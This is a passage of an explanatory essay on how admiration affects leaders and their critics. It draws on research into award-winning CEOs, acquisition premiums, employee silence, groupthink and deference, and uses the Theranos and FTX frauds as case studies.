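| Total pay by the end of the award year | +$7.8 million | −$0.8 million | +$8.6 million |
| Salary and bonus by the end of the award year | +$0.2 million | +$0.2 million | about zero |

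The second column of figures shows why the winners need to be compared with matched non-winners. Each company's forecast was based on its previous three years, which had been unusually good, so even people who won nothing fell 35% short of it. The winners fell 61% short, but more than half of that shortfall had nothing to do with the prize. Other versions of the comparison put the winners' extra shortfall at as little as 15%.

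The winners' pay rose while their companies fell behind, and almost all the increase came as shares and stock options. Winners also seem to have spent more time on other things. In a given year, 6.8% of them sat on at least five outside boards, compared with 3.2% of other chief executives, and they were nearly twice as likely to write a book. Malmendier and Tate warn that these results are fragile, because few chief executives write books or sit on that many boards. Winners also had slightly better golf handicaps (14.3 against 15.5), but they may have been better golfers before they won.

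The decline was concentrated in companies with weak governance, which Malmendier and Tate define as having many rules that protect managers from a takeover. Winners there did 23% worse than their matches over three years, and their pay rose by $9.4 million more. In companies with few such rules, winners did 7% better than their matches, a difference that could easily be chance, and got no unusual rise in pay. Malmendier and Tate conclude that boards should monitor chief executives more closely after a prize.

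That is probably good advice, but the evidence that governance makes the difference is weaker than it looks. Over three years, the gap between the well governed and badly governed companies is about 30 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 26 points, calculated from the published statistics. After one year, the gap is 24 points with a standard error of 12, which is borderline statistically significant.

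Matching can only balance characteristics that researchers can measure. A magazine editor may pick a chief executive because the company is in fashion, and the company could later lose favour even without the award. Earlier share returns suggest this may be part of the explanation. Between one and three years before the award, the winners' shares had returned 114% on average and their matches' shares 72%. When Malmendier and Tate matched companies directly on such characteristics and adjusted for remaining differences, the extra shortfall fell from 26% to 15%.

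A share price may also fall because investors paid too much for a famous name and later realised it, even if the chief executive's decisions got no worse. Return on assets would be a better sign of bad decisions, but the difference of 2.3 points between winners and their matches could be chance. Even if the decisions did get worse, the reason may be that a celebrity has less time for the job. The study is fairly good evidence that companies disappoint after their leader wins a prize, but only indirect evidence that the prize damages the leader's judgement.

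Wade, Porac and colleagues studied the effects of medals that the magazine *Financial World* gave to chief executives, using data on 278 large companies from 1992 to 1996. The share prices of winners' companies rose slightly in the days after the announcement, but after 240 days they were about 8% below the level predicted from the overall market. The medals made no difference to profitability over the following year. A medal raised a chief executive's pay that year by about 10%, but past winners earned less than other chief executives when their companies made a loss.

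These results agree with the later ones on share prices and pay, but the two sets are not independent because Malmendier and Tate's sample includes the gold and silver medals from the same magazine. Wade and colleagues compared winners with the market rather than with people who nearly won, so regression to the mean may explain part of the 8%.

### Praise in the press and the price of takeovers

Takeovers show judgement more directly, because the buyer has to name a price. Buyers usually pay a premium over the target's market value. In a 1997 study of 106 large acquisitions, Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick found that premiums were higher when the buyer had recently done well, when the press had recently praised its chief executive, and when the chief executive scored high on a measure of self-importance. These links were stronger when the buyer's board contained many of its own managers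 or when the chief executive also chaired the board.

The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more when the premium and the signs of hubris were greater. This suggests that many of these chief executives overrated what they could do with the businesses they bought. A high premium is not necessarily a mistake, because a company that can run the target better should be willing to pay more for it, and a company that has done well may be right to think it can.

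Hayward and Hambrick inferred hubris from praise and success and did not measure what the chief executives believed. Park and colleagues measured self-belief and also had data on press coverage. In their survey, chief executives with good press changed strategy less after poor results, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for flattery from colleagues. They suggest that chief executives don't regard journalists as experts on strategy and are more impressed by praise from their peers. If so, favourable articles may matter mainly because they attract flatterers.

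Press praise does not seem to make chief executives overpay for acquisitions in all circumstances. A later study, *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016), reports that celebrity chief executives tend to pay smaller premiums than others, but pay higher ones when their company's results depart from the industry average. This may be because famous leaders are usually careful to protect their reputation but take more risks when results are unusual.

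### When overconfidence helps

Praise and power seem to make overconfidence worse, but overconfidence may also have benefits. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012) found that from 1993 to 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation. They also obtained more patents, and their patents were cited more often, even compared with companies that spent the same on research. This held only in innovative industries. Companies with overconfident chief executives also had more volatile shares, but the study found no sign of lower sales, profitability or market value.

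*CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* supports the same conclusion with earlier data on 290 firms and 627 chief executives from 1980 to 1994. A firm's patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, rose by 25% to 35% after an overconfident chief executive arrived. The increase was larger in more competitive industries.

Both studies classify people as overconfident partly or wholly because they kept stock options that a cautious person would have cashed in. But they may have kept them because they knew the company had good research under way. Companies with promising research may also prefer to hire optimists. Hirshleifer and colleagues doubt that hiring is the main explanation, because the results hold when they leave out managers who had recently joined. However, a good chief executive who correctly expects success would look overconfident by this measure for as long as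 they stayed.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the survey in which flattered chief executives clung to their strategies. That survey measured how highly leaders rated themselves against their peers and what they did after poor results, whereas holding on to options shows faith in the company's future. A leader with plenty of that faith can start an ambitious research programme and then refuse to stop it when it fails. The same refusal is a virtue if the programme needs ten years to work, and in the third year nobody can be sure whether it is failing or just slow.

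Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that overconfidence helps with research because most managers are too cautious, so some excess confidence brings them closer to what shareholders want. It can hurt in takeovers, where a self-important chief executive may build an empire because they overestimate how well they can control "a wider domain". This is a conjecture, but it fits the pattern of a leader who succeeds in one field and then trusts the same judgement in another.

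Overconfidence can improve a leader's decision when it offsets excessive caution. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and has a 30% chance of bringing in $500 million. On average it gains $50 million (0.3 × 500 − 100). A chief executive who expects to lose their job if the project fails may insist on a 50% chance of success, and so turn down a good investment. If the same executive overestimates every chance of success by 20 percentage points, they will put this one at 50% and approve the project.

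Now suppose the leader is a founder with enough votes to be safe from dismissal. The project breaks even at a 20% chance of success, so this founder would sensibly accept anything above that. But if the founder also adds 20 points to every estimate, they will mistake a 10% chance for a 30% chance and go ahead with a project that loses $50 million on average. Overconfidence, which is useful in a leader who has reason to be timid, is therefore harmful in one whom admiration has already made secure.

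Even a good gamble is riskier for some people than for others. If 20 companies each try the project with a 30% chance of success, about six will succeed, and together they will gain about $1 billion on average. The chance that all of them fail is less than one in a thousand if their results are independent. An investor who owns shares in all 20 can therefore welcome bold leaders in each, and customers benefit from whatever the successful companies invent. But an employee works at only one of the companies, and its project has a 70% chance of failing. Citizens are in a similar position when a bold leader takes over part of their government, because they cannot spread the risk over 20 governments.

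## Why do people inside the organisation keep their doubts to themselves?

Employees whose jobs depend on one risky project have a strong interest in telling the boss when it looks doomed, yet many say nothing. An engineer who thinks a founder's launch date is impossible may expect the founder to punish her for saying so (fear), may expect him to hear her out and change nothing (futility), or may decide that someone who has been right so often must have seen something she missed (deference). Only deference comes directly from admiration, since people can also fear a boss they despise or find it pointless to argue with one they think mediocre.

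Admiration can still produce fear indirectly. If a board admires a founder enough to let the founder dismiss anyone, the staff have more to fear, whatever they think of the founder.

Fear, futility and deference can all produce the same silence in a meeting, but an anonymous survey might tell them apart. A frightened engineer could safely report her doubt. An engineer who thinks speaking up is futile might also report it, if she bothered to fill in the form. An engineer who defers to the leader would have no doubt to report, because she has already talked herself out of it.

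### What employees say about their silence

In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed that silence can spread through a whole organisation. In their theory, it starts with managers who dislike criticism and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. These managers keep decisions at the top, give staff few ways to object, and react badly to objections. Employees notice this, discuss it, and conclude together that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort.

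This theory therefore attributes employees' silence to fear and a sense that speaking up is futile. In the theory, managers believe that management knows best, but their employees may find that belief ridiculous.

Morrison and Milliken's 2000 paper had no original data, but three years later they and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees. Of these, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was that others would think badly of them. About a quarter thought that speaking up would achieve nothing, and slightly fewer feared retaliation. With only 40 people these percentages are rough, but they suggest that much of the fear is about reputation and relationships rather than being fired.

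James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed 190 employees of a multinational technology company. About half felt that it was not safe to speak up, although the company had formal channels for complaints. Some cited vague stories about people who had said something in public and then disappeared from the company. In a 2011 paper, Detert and Edmondson traced this caution to five unspoken rules:

- The boss is attached to the way things are done now, and will take a suggestion as criticism.
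- Don't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up damages careers.

After the interviews, the researchers ran a second study to check whether people elsewhere held the same rules. They then wrote a questionnaire to measure how strongly people believed each rule, and used it in two more studies. People who believed the rules more strongly stayed silent more, even after the researchers allowed for other personal and workplace influences. People may carry these rules from one job to the next, so staff may be afraid to speak up even if their leader has never punished anyone.

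The questionnaires can't establish that the rules cause the silence, because people who keep quiet for other reasons may adopt a rule to justify it. None of the five rules is that the leader knows better. The closest is the rule about solid data, since people who follow it keep quiet when they have only a hunch. But interviews are a poor way to find deference, because people who have dropped a doubt may not remember having had it. Research on employee voice (speaking up about problems) therefore supports fear and futility as explanations for silence much better than it supports deference, partly because of how researchers collect the evidence.

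Rank also affects who speaks up. *How safe is too safe?* (2026), a theoretical paper on how safe people feel to take risks in front of colleagues, cites earlier research in which people who felt they had little power were substantially more likely to stay silent. Powerful people feel less inhibited, so they have less to gain from a safer atmosphere. A founder who enjoys arguing may find it hard to imagine how an argument feels to a junior employee.

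### Fear at Nokia

Nokia sold more mobile phones than any other company when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Six years later it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 people, including top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, to find out what had happened inside the company between 2005 and 2010. They published their study in 2016.

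In their account, Nokia's top managers feared competitors and investors, and demanded new phones quickly without fully explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom had a reputation for shouting, and worried about losing rank or their jobs, so they kept quiet about delays or gave optimistic reports. Many top managers lacked the technical knowledge to recognise this. They overestimated what the software teams could deliver, and put too much of the company's effort into the next few phones and too little into a better operating system.

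The middle managers knew about the problems and hid them out of fear. They did not think their superiors understood software better than they did. A company can therefore suffer badly from silence even when nobody treats its leader as a genius.

The interviews took place after Nokia had lost, however, so its managers may have read fear into events in hindsight, as journalists did with arrogance at Cisco. A manager who made a bad forecast in good faith also has a reason to remember being too scared to make a better one. The interviews are so detailed and numerous that it is hard to believe the fear was invented, but they can't establish that Nokia would have beaten Apple if its managers had spoken up, since other phone makers lost to Apple too.

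### Hierarchy in the Himalayas

Company histories seldom show how often silence does harm. Mountaineering has clearer outcomes, such as whether climbers reach the summit and whether they survive. In *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams* (2015), Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky studied whether teams from more hierarchical countries fare differently. According to INSEAD, the business school where Swaab works, the data cover about a century of Himalayan climbing, with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 expeditions. The researchers measured hierarchy using national scores for how far people accept an unequal distribution of power.

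Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, and more of their climbers died. In a survey for the same study, expert climbers from 27 countries expected a hierarchical culture to improve a team's coordination but to make its members share less information and feel less safe speaking up. A climber in such a team might see the weather turning and wait for the leader to mention it.

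But both results could also arise if hierarchical teams simply turn back less often. *Fatalities in High Altitude Mountaineering*, a review of research on climbing deaths, reports that the summit attempt is generally the most dangerous part of an expedition for its members. A team that turns back less often would therefore have more successes and more deaths, even if everybody spoke freely. Anicich and colleagues allowed for differences in attitudes to risk, but measures of those attitudes are unlikely to predict what a particular team will do near the top. The survey recorded what climbers expect to happen, which may differ from what happens.

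Country-level data have further limits. Everyone from one country gets the same score, so a French team with a tyrannical leader counts as exactly as hierarchical as a French team of equals. Despite the 30,625 climbers, the study has at most 56 different values of hierarchy to compare. Deaths are also rare. On Everest about 1% of climbers have died since 1990, according to the University of Washington. If the rate were similar across the whole sample, only about 300 deaths would have to be spread over those 56 countries. (The true number may well be higher, since some peaks are more dangerous than Everest.)

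Countries differ in more than hierarchy. The review of climbing deaths describes citizenship as a significant confounder, meaning that it is associated with other things that affect the risk. One of them could be the choice of mountain. On peaks above 8,000 metres, between 4 and 134 of every 1,000 people who reach the summit die on the way down, depending on the peak. If climbers from hierarchical countries preferred the deadlier peaks, more of them would die however well they communicated. Anicich and colleagues reduced this concern by adjusting for environmental factors, characteristics of the expedition and the country, and other cultural values.

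If national wealth or fitness explained the results, solo climbers from hierarchical countries should have shown the same pattern as teams, but they did not. This is the best reason to think that something about groups is responsible. It is not conclusive, because people who climb alone are unusual, and there are fewer solo expeditions, which makes an effect harder to detect.

Even if hierarchy does cause deaths, the study can't distinguish climbers who fear the leader from those who trust the leader's judgement. The study is also evidence for strong leadership, because the hierarchical teams reached the top more often.

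### Leaders who dominate the discussion

Experiments can better help identify the cause because researchers decide who leads and how. Tost, Gino and Larrick, in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), reported three studies in which leaders who felt powerful talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. These effects appeared only when the leader held a formal position. In one study, 106 students in 20 teams ran a simulated Everest expedition, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Power, Leadership Communication, and Organizational Culture*.

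These results are hard to rely on. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after an internal investigation found that her research was based on falsified data (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked the judge to reconsider one of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

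The paper on powerful leaders is not one of the four whose data the research blog Data Colada challenged in 2023. But its entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators state who collected the data for each study, lists her as involved in data collection for all three of the paper's studies. The site's organisers have not vetted these answers. Her involvement is not evidence of fraud, but the three studies are too uncertain to support an argument until other researchers have repeated them.

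An older experiment supports part of the same idea. In 1985 Carrie Leana published a study of 208 students who worked on a business problem in 52 teams of four. Teams proposed and discussed fewer solutions when the leader pushed a preferred solution than when the leader invited everybody to contribute. The students had no careers at stake, so they had little to fear. They may have thought it pointless to suggest alternatives to someone who had already chosen, or they may have assumed that the leader's solution was good enough. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and fewer proposals don't necessarily mean a worse decision.

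Employees who think speaking up is futile are sometimes right. In experiments by See and colleagues, people who felt powerful gave less weight to other people's estimates. If an employee's advice will change very little, even a small risk may keep them quiet.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of silence near the top of an organisation in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. In groupthink, as he defined it, members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They hold back their doubts, put pressure on anyone who objects, and take everyone else's silence for consent.

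One of Janis's main cases was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy let about 1,400 Cuban exiles invade Cuba, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, had opposed the plan in writing but said little in the decisive meetings. He later reproached himself for staying so quiet, but also thought that objecting would have achieved little except to make him known as a nuisance. His explanation is mostly about futility, with some fear for his reputation.

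Schlesinger also recalled admiration as a reason for the silence. Kennedy had won the nomination and the election against the odds, and the people around him thought he had "the Midas touch". Winning elections is weak evidence of skill at judging an invasion plan, so some of them seem to have mistaken a successful leader for a genius in every field.

The main criticism of Janis is that he started from famous disasters and looked for groupthink in them, with only two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, for comparison. Historians rarely study close-knit groups that agree quickly and turn out to be right. Without such groups, nobody can tell whether the wish to agree makes disasters more likely or is just common in all groups. In Leana's experiment, members of close-knit teams also held back less information than members of other teams, which contradicts Janis on this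 point.

In 1998 Randall Peterson and colleagues compared the top management teams of seven large American companies, each during a successful period and an unsuccessful one. The successful teams showed some signs of groupthink, including cohesion and strong, opinionated leaders. Unsuccessful teams sometimes argued until they split into factions. These findings seem to seriously challenge Janis's account of groupthink, but writers who know that a company succeeded may overstate how united its managers were, just as groups in Staw's experiment overstated their own unity after being told they had succeeded.

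Groupthink plausibly describes some meetings, and Schlesinger's memoir is good evidence that able people keep quiet in them. But the support for groupthink as a general theory of why decisions fail is much weaker than one would expect from its fame.

### Awe and deference

Research on awe of leaders bears on whether admiration by itself keeps people quiet, but most of it is theory. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2025 paper by Jochen Menges and colleagues on how leaders inspire awe. One way is exceptional performance, such as Warren Buffett's long record as an investor, which makes people wonder how the leader did it. Menges and his colleagues warn that hero worship can lead to conformity, fear of dissent and a loss of critical thinking. These are predictions from a conceptual framework, and Menges says that awe is difficult to study in experiments.

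In an earlier study, Menges and others found that followers of charismatic leaders hold back the expression of their emotions, which the researchers call the "awestruck effect". Followers showed more emotion when a leader paid attention to them as individuals. In another set of experiments, the researchers found that people credited little-known leaders with more charisma when the leaders were pictured against mountains or grand buildings than against plain walls. Neither study tested whether awe makes people withhold doubts about a plan, and someone who hides their emotions can still point out a problem with it.

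Other research is mixed. In a study published in 2003, Ronit Kark, Boas Shamir and Gilad Chen surveyed 888 bank employees who worked under 76 branch managers. Employees who identified personally with an inspiring manager were more dependent on that manager. But inspiring managers also had employees who felt more capable, apparently because they identified with their branch as a group. In experiments that Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues published in 2010, people who felt awe were less easily persuaded by weak arguments. But they weren't in awe of the person making the argument, and awe of a speaker might make people easier to persuade.

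A 1966 experiment comes closer to deference at work. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 hospital nurses and tell each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the drug's box. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Yet when the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse. People seem to be poor judges of their own deference, as they are of their own halo effects.

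The nurses did not know the drug. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with Valium, which nurses knew well, and allowed them to consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. This fits the idea that people defer most where they know least, which would make an admired leader's staff least likely to object on subjects that are new to everyone. But the experiments can't separate deference from fear. The nurses may also have been afraid of doctors, and a nurse who knows a drug is dangerous has a stronger case for standing up to one.

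Real organisations often mix the two as well. At the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001, leaders cultivated an image of brilliance and told employees that they belonged to an elite, according to research by Dennis Tourish summarised in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. But Enron also ranked its employees and threatened the lowest group with dismissal, and a senior employee described an unwritten rule of "no bad news". Employees who kept quiet might have been in awe of their leaders, frightened, or both.

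Admiration doesn't always stop bad news. The flattered chief executives in Park and colleagues' survey heard about problems as often as others did. But deference can do harm even when the people who defer are reasonable, aren't afraid and don't overrate the leader. Suppose that 20 employees each notice a different flaw in a leader's plan, and each correctly believes there is a 90% chance that the leader has already thought of it. Raising the flaw may seem like a waste of the leader's time, so nobody does. On average, the leader will have missed two of the 20 flaws, and if the chances are independent, the probability that the leader has thought of them all is about 12% (0.9²⁰).

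## Why do investors, boards, journalists and peers hold back criticism?

Rivals, reporters and other firms' investors often hold back criticism of an admired leader, though they should find it easier than employees to speak up because the leader can't dismiss them. The best measurements of this come from science, where researchers can count what people publish in a field before and after its leading figure dies.

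### When star scientists die

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about 41% died suddenly. The study worked as follows:

1. For each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, software found other papers on the same subject from their titles, abstracts and keywords. Each set of papers counted as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields.
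2. The researchers matched these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who had not died. The matched papers came from the same journal and year, and the two stars' ages differed by no more than five years.
3. They compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups after the death, leaving out the star's own papers.

| Papers in the dead star's subfields | Change compared with matched subfields |
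|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, in the most cited 1% of all papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, in the least cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |

The 9% has a margin of error from about 2.5% to 15%. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before and were not the star's old competitors, though few were new to science. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere. They did not publish more in total, so they must have dropped other work.

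Only three of the 452 star scientists had sat on a panel that awards federal research grants in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal, so few could have used such positions to keep outsiders out. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were mostly deterred by the prospect of challenging a star. The pattern of publication supports this, as outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the deaths of the more cited half of the stars and by only 4% after the deaths of the rest.

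But the stars' co-authors may have blocked some outsiders. Among the more cited stars, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 14% where few of the star's co-authors had sat on grant panels, and did not rise where more of them had. This is a correlation, because co-authors were not assigned to grant panels at random.

Azoulay and colleagues also inferred deterrence partly by ruling out other explanations. An outsider may have stayed away because the star seemed likely to solve the problem first, which is a sensible reason to work on something else. They also found no sign that the new papers overturned what the subfield believed, so the papers were not necessarily criticism.

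They leave open whether the result applies to research in companies. The part most likely to carry over is that outsiders can stay away even when nobody threatens them. But business rivals can make money from a weakness they spot in a famous company, so they have a stronger reason to challenge a star than most scientists do. Investors can also profit from a listed company's weakness by selling its shares short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Shorting a private company is very hard, so an investor who doubts one usually declines to invest and says nothing.

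### How the press makes a celebrity

Scientists become stars largely through the judgement of other scientists, while chief executives depend more on journalists, who usually can't judge their work as closely. In 2004 the management researchers Mathew Hayward, Violina Rindova and Timothy Pollock proposed that journalists turn some chief executives into celebrities by crediting them with their firms' results. They argued that reporters want a story with a hero, and that a chief executive who breaks with an industry's habits makes a good one. Pollock, quoted by the Academy of Management, says chief executives get credit for "all kinds of stuff that it takes a team" to do.

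In the last step of their theory, celebrity CEOs believe the coverage. Hayward says in CU Boulder's *Celebrity CEOs Might Be Hazardous to Firms' Health, Says CU-Boulder Professor* (2004) that they come to "see themselves as invincible". The evidence for this step is mixed, since flattery from colleagues seemed to matter more than press praise in Park et al.'s survey.

The later theory paper *The shackles of CEO celebrity* argues that the press casts famous chief executives in one of four roles: creator, transformer, rebel or saviour. If so, the role may also reduce criticism. When a rebel ignores normal accounting, people may see it as part of the character rather than a warning.

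### Chains of endorsement

Praise from many investors can rest on one investor's judgement, even though it seems more reliable than praise from journalists because investors risk their own money. Suppose that good and bad companies are equally common, and that an investor who investigates a company judges it correctly 70% of the time. If ten investors investigate separately and all approve, the odds that the company is good are about 4,800 to 1, or (0.7/0.3)¹⁰. If one investigates and approves, and the other nine copy that decision, the odds are 7 to 3.

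It can be reasonable for each investor to follow earlier ones, as the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992. Suppose investors decide in turn, see what earlier ones did but not why, and stay out if they are undecided. If the first two invest, both must have liked what they found. A third who finds something worrying now has two good findings against one bad one, so the odds still favour investing. Everyone after that is in the same position, so nobody can tell from their decisions what they found. If each investor has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bad company, the first two will both be wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Everyone else then invests too, even if most of them have found something worrying.

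Lies, admiration for the founder and fear of lawsuits all played a part in the two best-known recent cases, though this example involves none of them.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, and claimed that it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Investors put in more than $700 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, the company's own analyser could do only a few tests, and the company ran most of the rest on machines made by other manufacturers. Holmes told investors to expect over $100 million in revenue in 2014, but the company took in little more than $100,000.

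Testimony at Elizabeth Holmes's trial in 2021 shows how one endorsement led to the next. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state and a Theranos director, asked his lawyer, Daniel Mosley, to look at the company. Mosley invested about $6 million and introduced the company to three rich families, who invested a total of about $350 million. He had relied partly on a favourable report that carried the logo of the drug company Pfizer, and he thought Pfizer had written it. Theranos had written the report, and Holmes admitted in court that she had added the logo. A Pfizer scientist who assessed Theranos in 2008 had found its answers evasive and advised against working with it.

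One phone call to Pfizer might have exposed this, but nobody made it. Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment for one of the families, testified that they worried about losing their chance to invest if they pried too much. Google's venture capital arm checked more directly by sending an employee to have a Theranos test at a pharmacy. Staff there wanted to take an ordinary tube of blood, and Google's investors did not invest. Their doubts did not become widely known until later, and investors have little reason to announce that they have turned a company down.

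According to *Bad Blood*, by the journalist John Carreyrou, the directors of Theranos decided in 2008 to replace Elizabeth Holmes as chief executive, and she talked them out of it within about two hours. Later directors included former cabinet members and military commanders, but most knew little about blood tests. One of them, the former secretary of state George Shultz, believed Holmes over his own grandson Tyler, who had worked in the company's laboratory and told him that its results were unreliable.

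Legal threats mattered most for people who had seen the laboratory. Theranos's lawyers pressed Tyler Shultz to name the people he had spoken to, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. He and Erika Cheung, another former employee, talked to Carreyrou anyway, and Cheung also complained to the federal regulator of laboratories. Carreyrou had first heard doubts from a pathologist who wrote a blog. He published his first article in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2015. Government inspectors then found that the laboratory put patients in immediate danger, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

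Investors had been shown forged evidence, and former employees had good reason to fear the lawyers, so admiration probably doesn't explain most of this. It best explains why George Shultz dismissed his grandson's warnings, and perhaps why wealthy families did not ask a specialist to test the machine. Google's check shows that an ordinary precaution could have exposed the deception.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019. Much of Alameda's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In November 2022 FTX collapsed with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

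TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that in April 2018 four Alameda executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned. In a planning document they accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote that he would "distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and they left with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Some of them warned leaders of the effective altruism movement, including the philosopher Will MacAskill. According to people TIME interviewed, the leaders treated the warnings as rumour or as an ordinary quarrel between founders.

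Another early employee kept quiet because Bankman-Fried had influence in the movement and speaking out might have ruled out a job there. The employee's motive was fear for a career more than admiration, although Bankman-Fried's influence came partly from admiration. The movement's leaders also had a financial motive to stay quiet. In under nine months in 2022, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

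Professional investors had less excuse for not checking. The venture capital firm Sequoia put more than $200 million into FTX and published an adoring profile of its founder, even though FTX had no real independent board. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reports that John Ray, who took over as chief executive in the bankruptcy, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

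But people who checked could also be deceived. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she prepared seven versions of its balance sheet for a lender that wanted to see the firm's finances, and that Bankman-Fried chose a misleading one. A court-appointed examiner later reported that FTX had paid more than $25 million to settle with whistleblowers.

A journalist and a competitor finally provided a check that worked. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets was a token FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange that owned a lot of the token, said Binance would sell its holdings. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

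### What effective altruists wrote afterwards

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) explains why he discounted warnings from people who left Alameda in 2018. By his account, they had called Bankman-Fried reckless and predicted that the firm would fail. Alameda then succeeded and firms such as Sequoia invested in FTX, which suggested to MacAskill that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of the critics seemed to agree, since they traded on FTX or took money from its fund. One former employee wrote that Bankman-Fried had "comprehensively won on our biggest concrete disagreements" and that they had "conceded epistemic defeat".

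Success was good evidence against the prediction that Alameda would fail, but it did little to rebut the claim that Bankman-Fried lied. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a founder is dishonest. If honest and dishonest founders are equally likely to build a huge company, the founder's success should leave that estimate at 30%. If lying to investors and customers makes that kind of success twice as likely, the estimate should rise to about 46%. Trusting a founder because the company has grown is an example of the halo effect, in which people who see talent also assume honesty.

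Whether MacAskill made this mistake depends on what people told him. He summarizes the complaints as being about management and risk, while TIME's sources say they warned him about dishonesty. A commenter on his post asked about the discrepancy.

Other comments on the post show people relying on endorsements instead of checking for themselves. In November 2021, one member estimated a 10% annual risk that FTX would lose customers' money through hacks or bad investments, not fraud, and cut the estimate to 5% the following March. This person later said they had become less worried partly because of Sequoia's investment, an audit and FTX's survival of a market crash. Another member had interviewed Bankman-Fried and thought his idea for putting Twitter on a blockchain was daft, but hesitated to dismiss it because Bankman-Fried knew more about the technology. This person still defends that kind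 of deference, which is reasonable here because blockchains were Bankman-Fried's own field.

MacAskill, in turn, endorsed Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce the two men, and Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied. Musk still asked a banker whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion available.

Several members reject the idea that the movement deferred too much:

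- One commenter describes it as a victim of Bankman-Fried's crimes, like his investors and customers.
- Another points out that anyone who foresaw the collapse could have made tens of millions of dollars, so missing it was not a fault peculiar to effective altruists. (Others reply that there was no safe way to place the bet.)
- A former Alameda employee argues in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who left before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its dealings with Alameda.

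Some critics of effective altruism also prefer other explanations. One commenter blames incentives, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to its money. Another blames the movement's ideas, and says that a group of mostly effective altruists committed the fraud partly because of consequentialist reasoning. MacAskill (2022) had likewise written in *A personal statement on FTX* that he used to think the movement's ideas were unlikely to be misused, and that he "was probably wrong".

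People who deferred can fairly say that everybody missed the fraud, so they were not unusually gullible. This does less to justify their deference, because professional investors may have missed the fraud for the same reason, by relying on each other. Those who deferred can also fairly say that they had no first-hand knowledge of the crime, but they did not need proof of a crime to decline to vouch for somebody.

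### Affective death spirals

Fifteen years before FTX collapsed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, described in *Affective Death Spirals* (2007) how admiration might grow without any new evidence. Unlike a chain of endorsements, in which the same judgement passes from person to person, this process can happen within one mind. People who like a leader think better of the leader's other qualities, which makes them like the leader more, and the cycle repeats. They also start to interpret unrelated events as proof that the leader was right.

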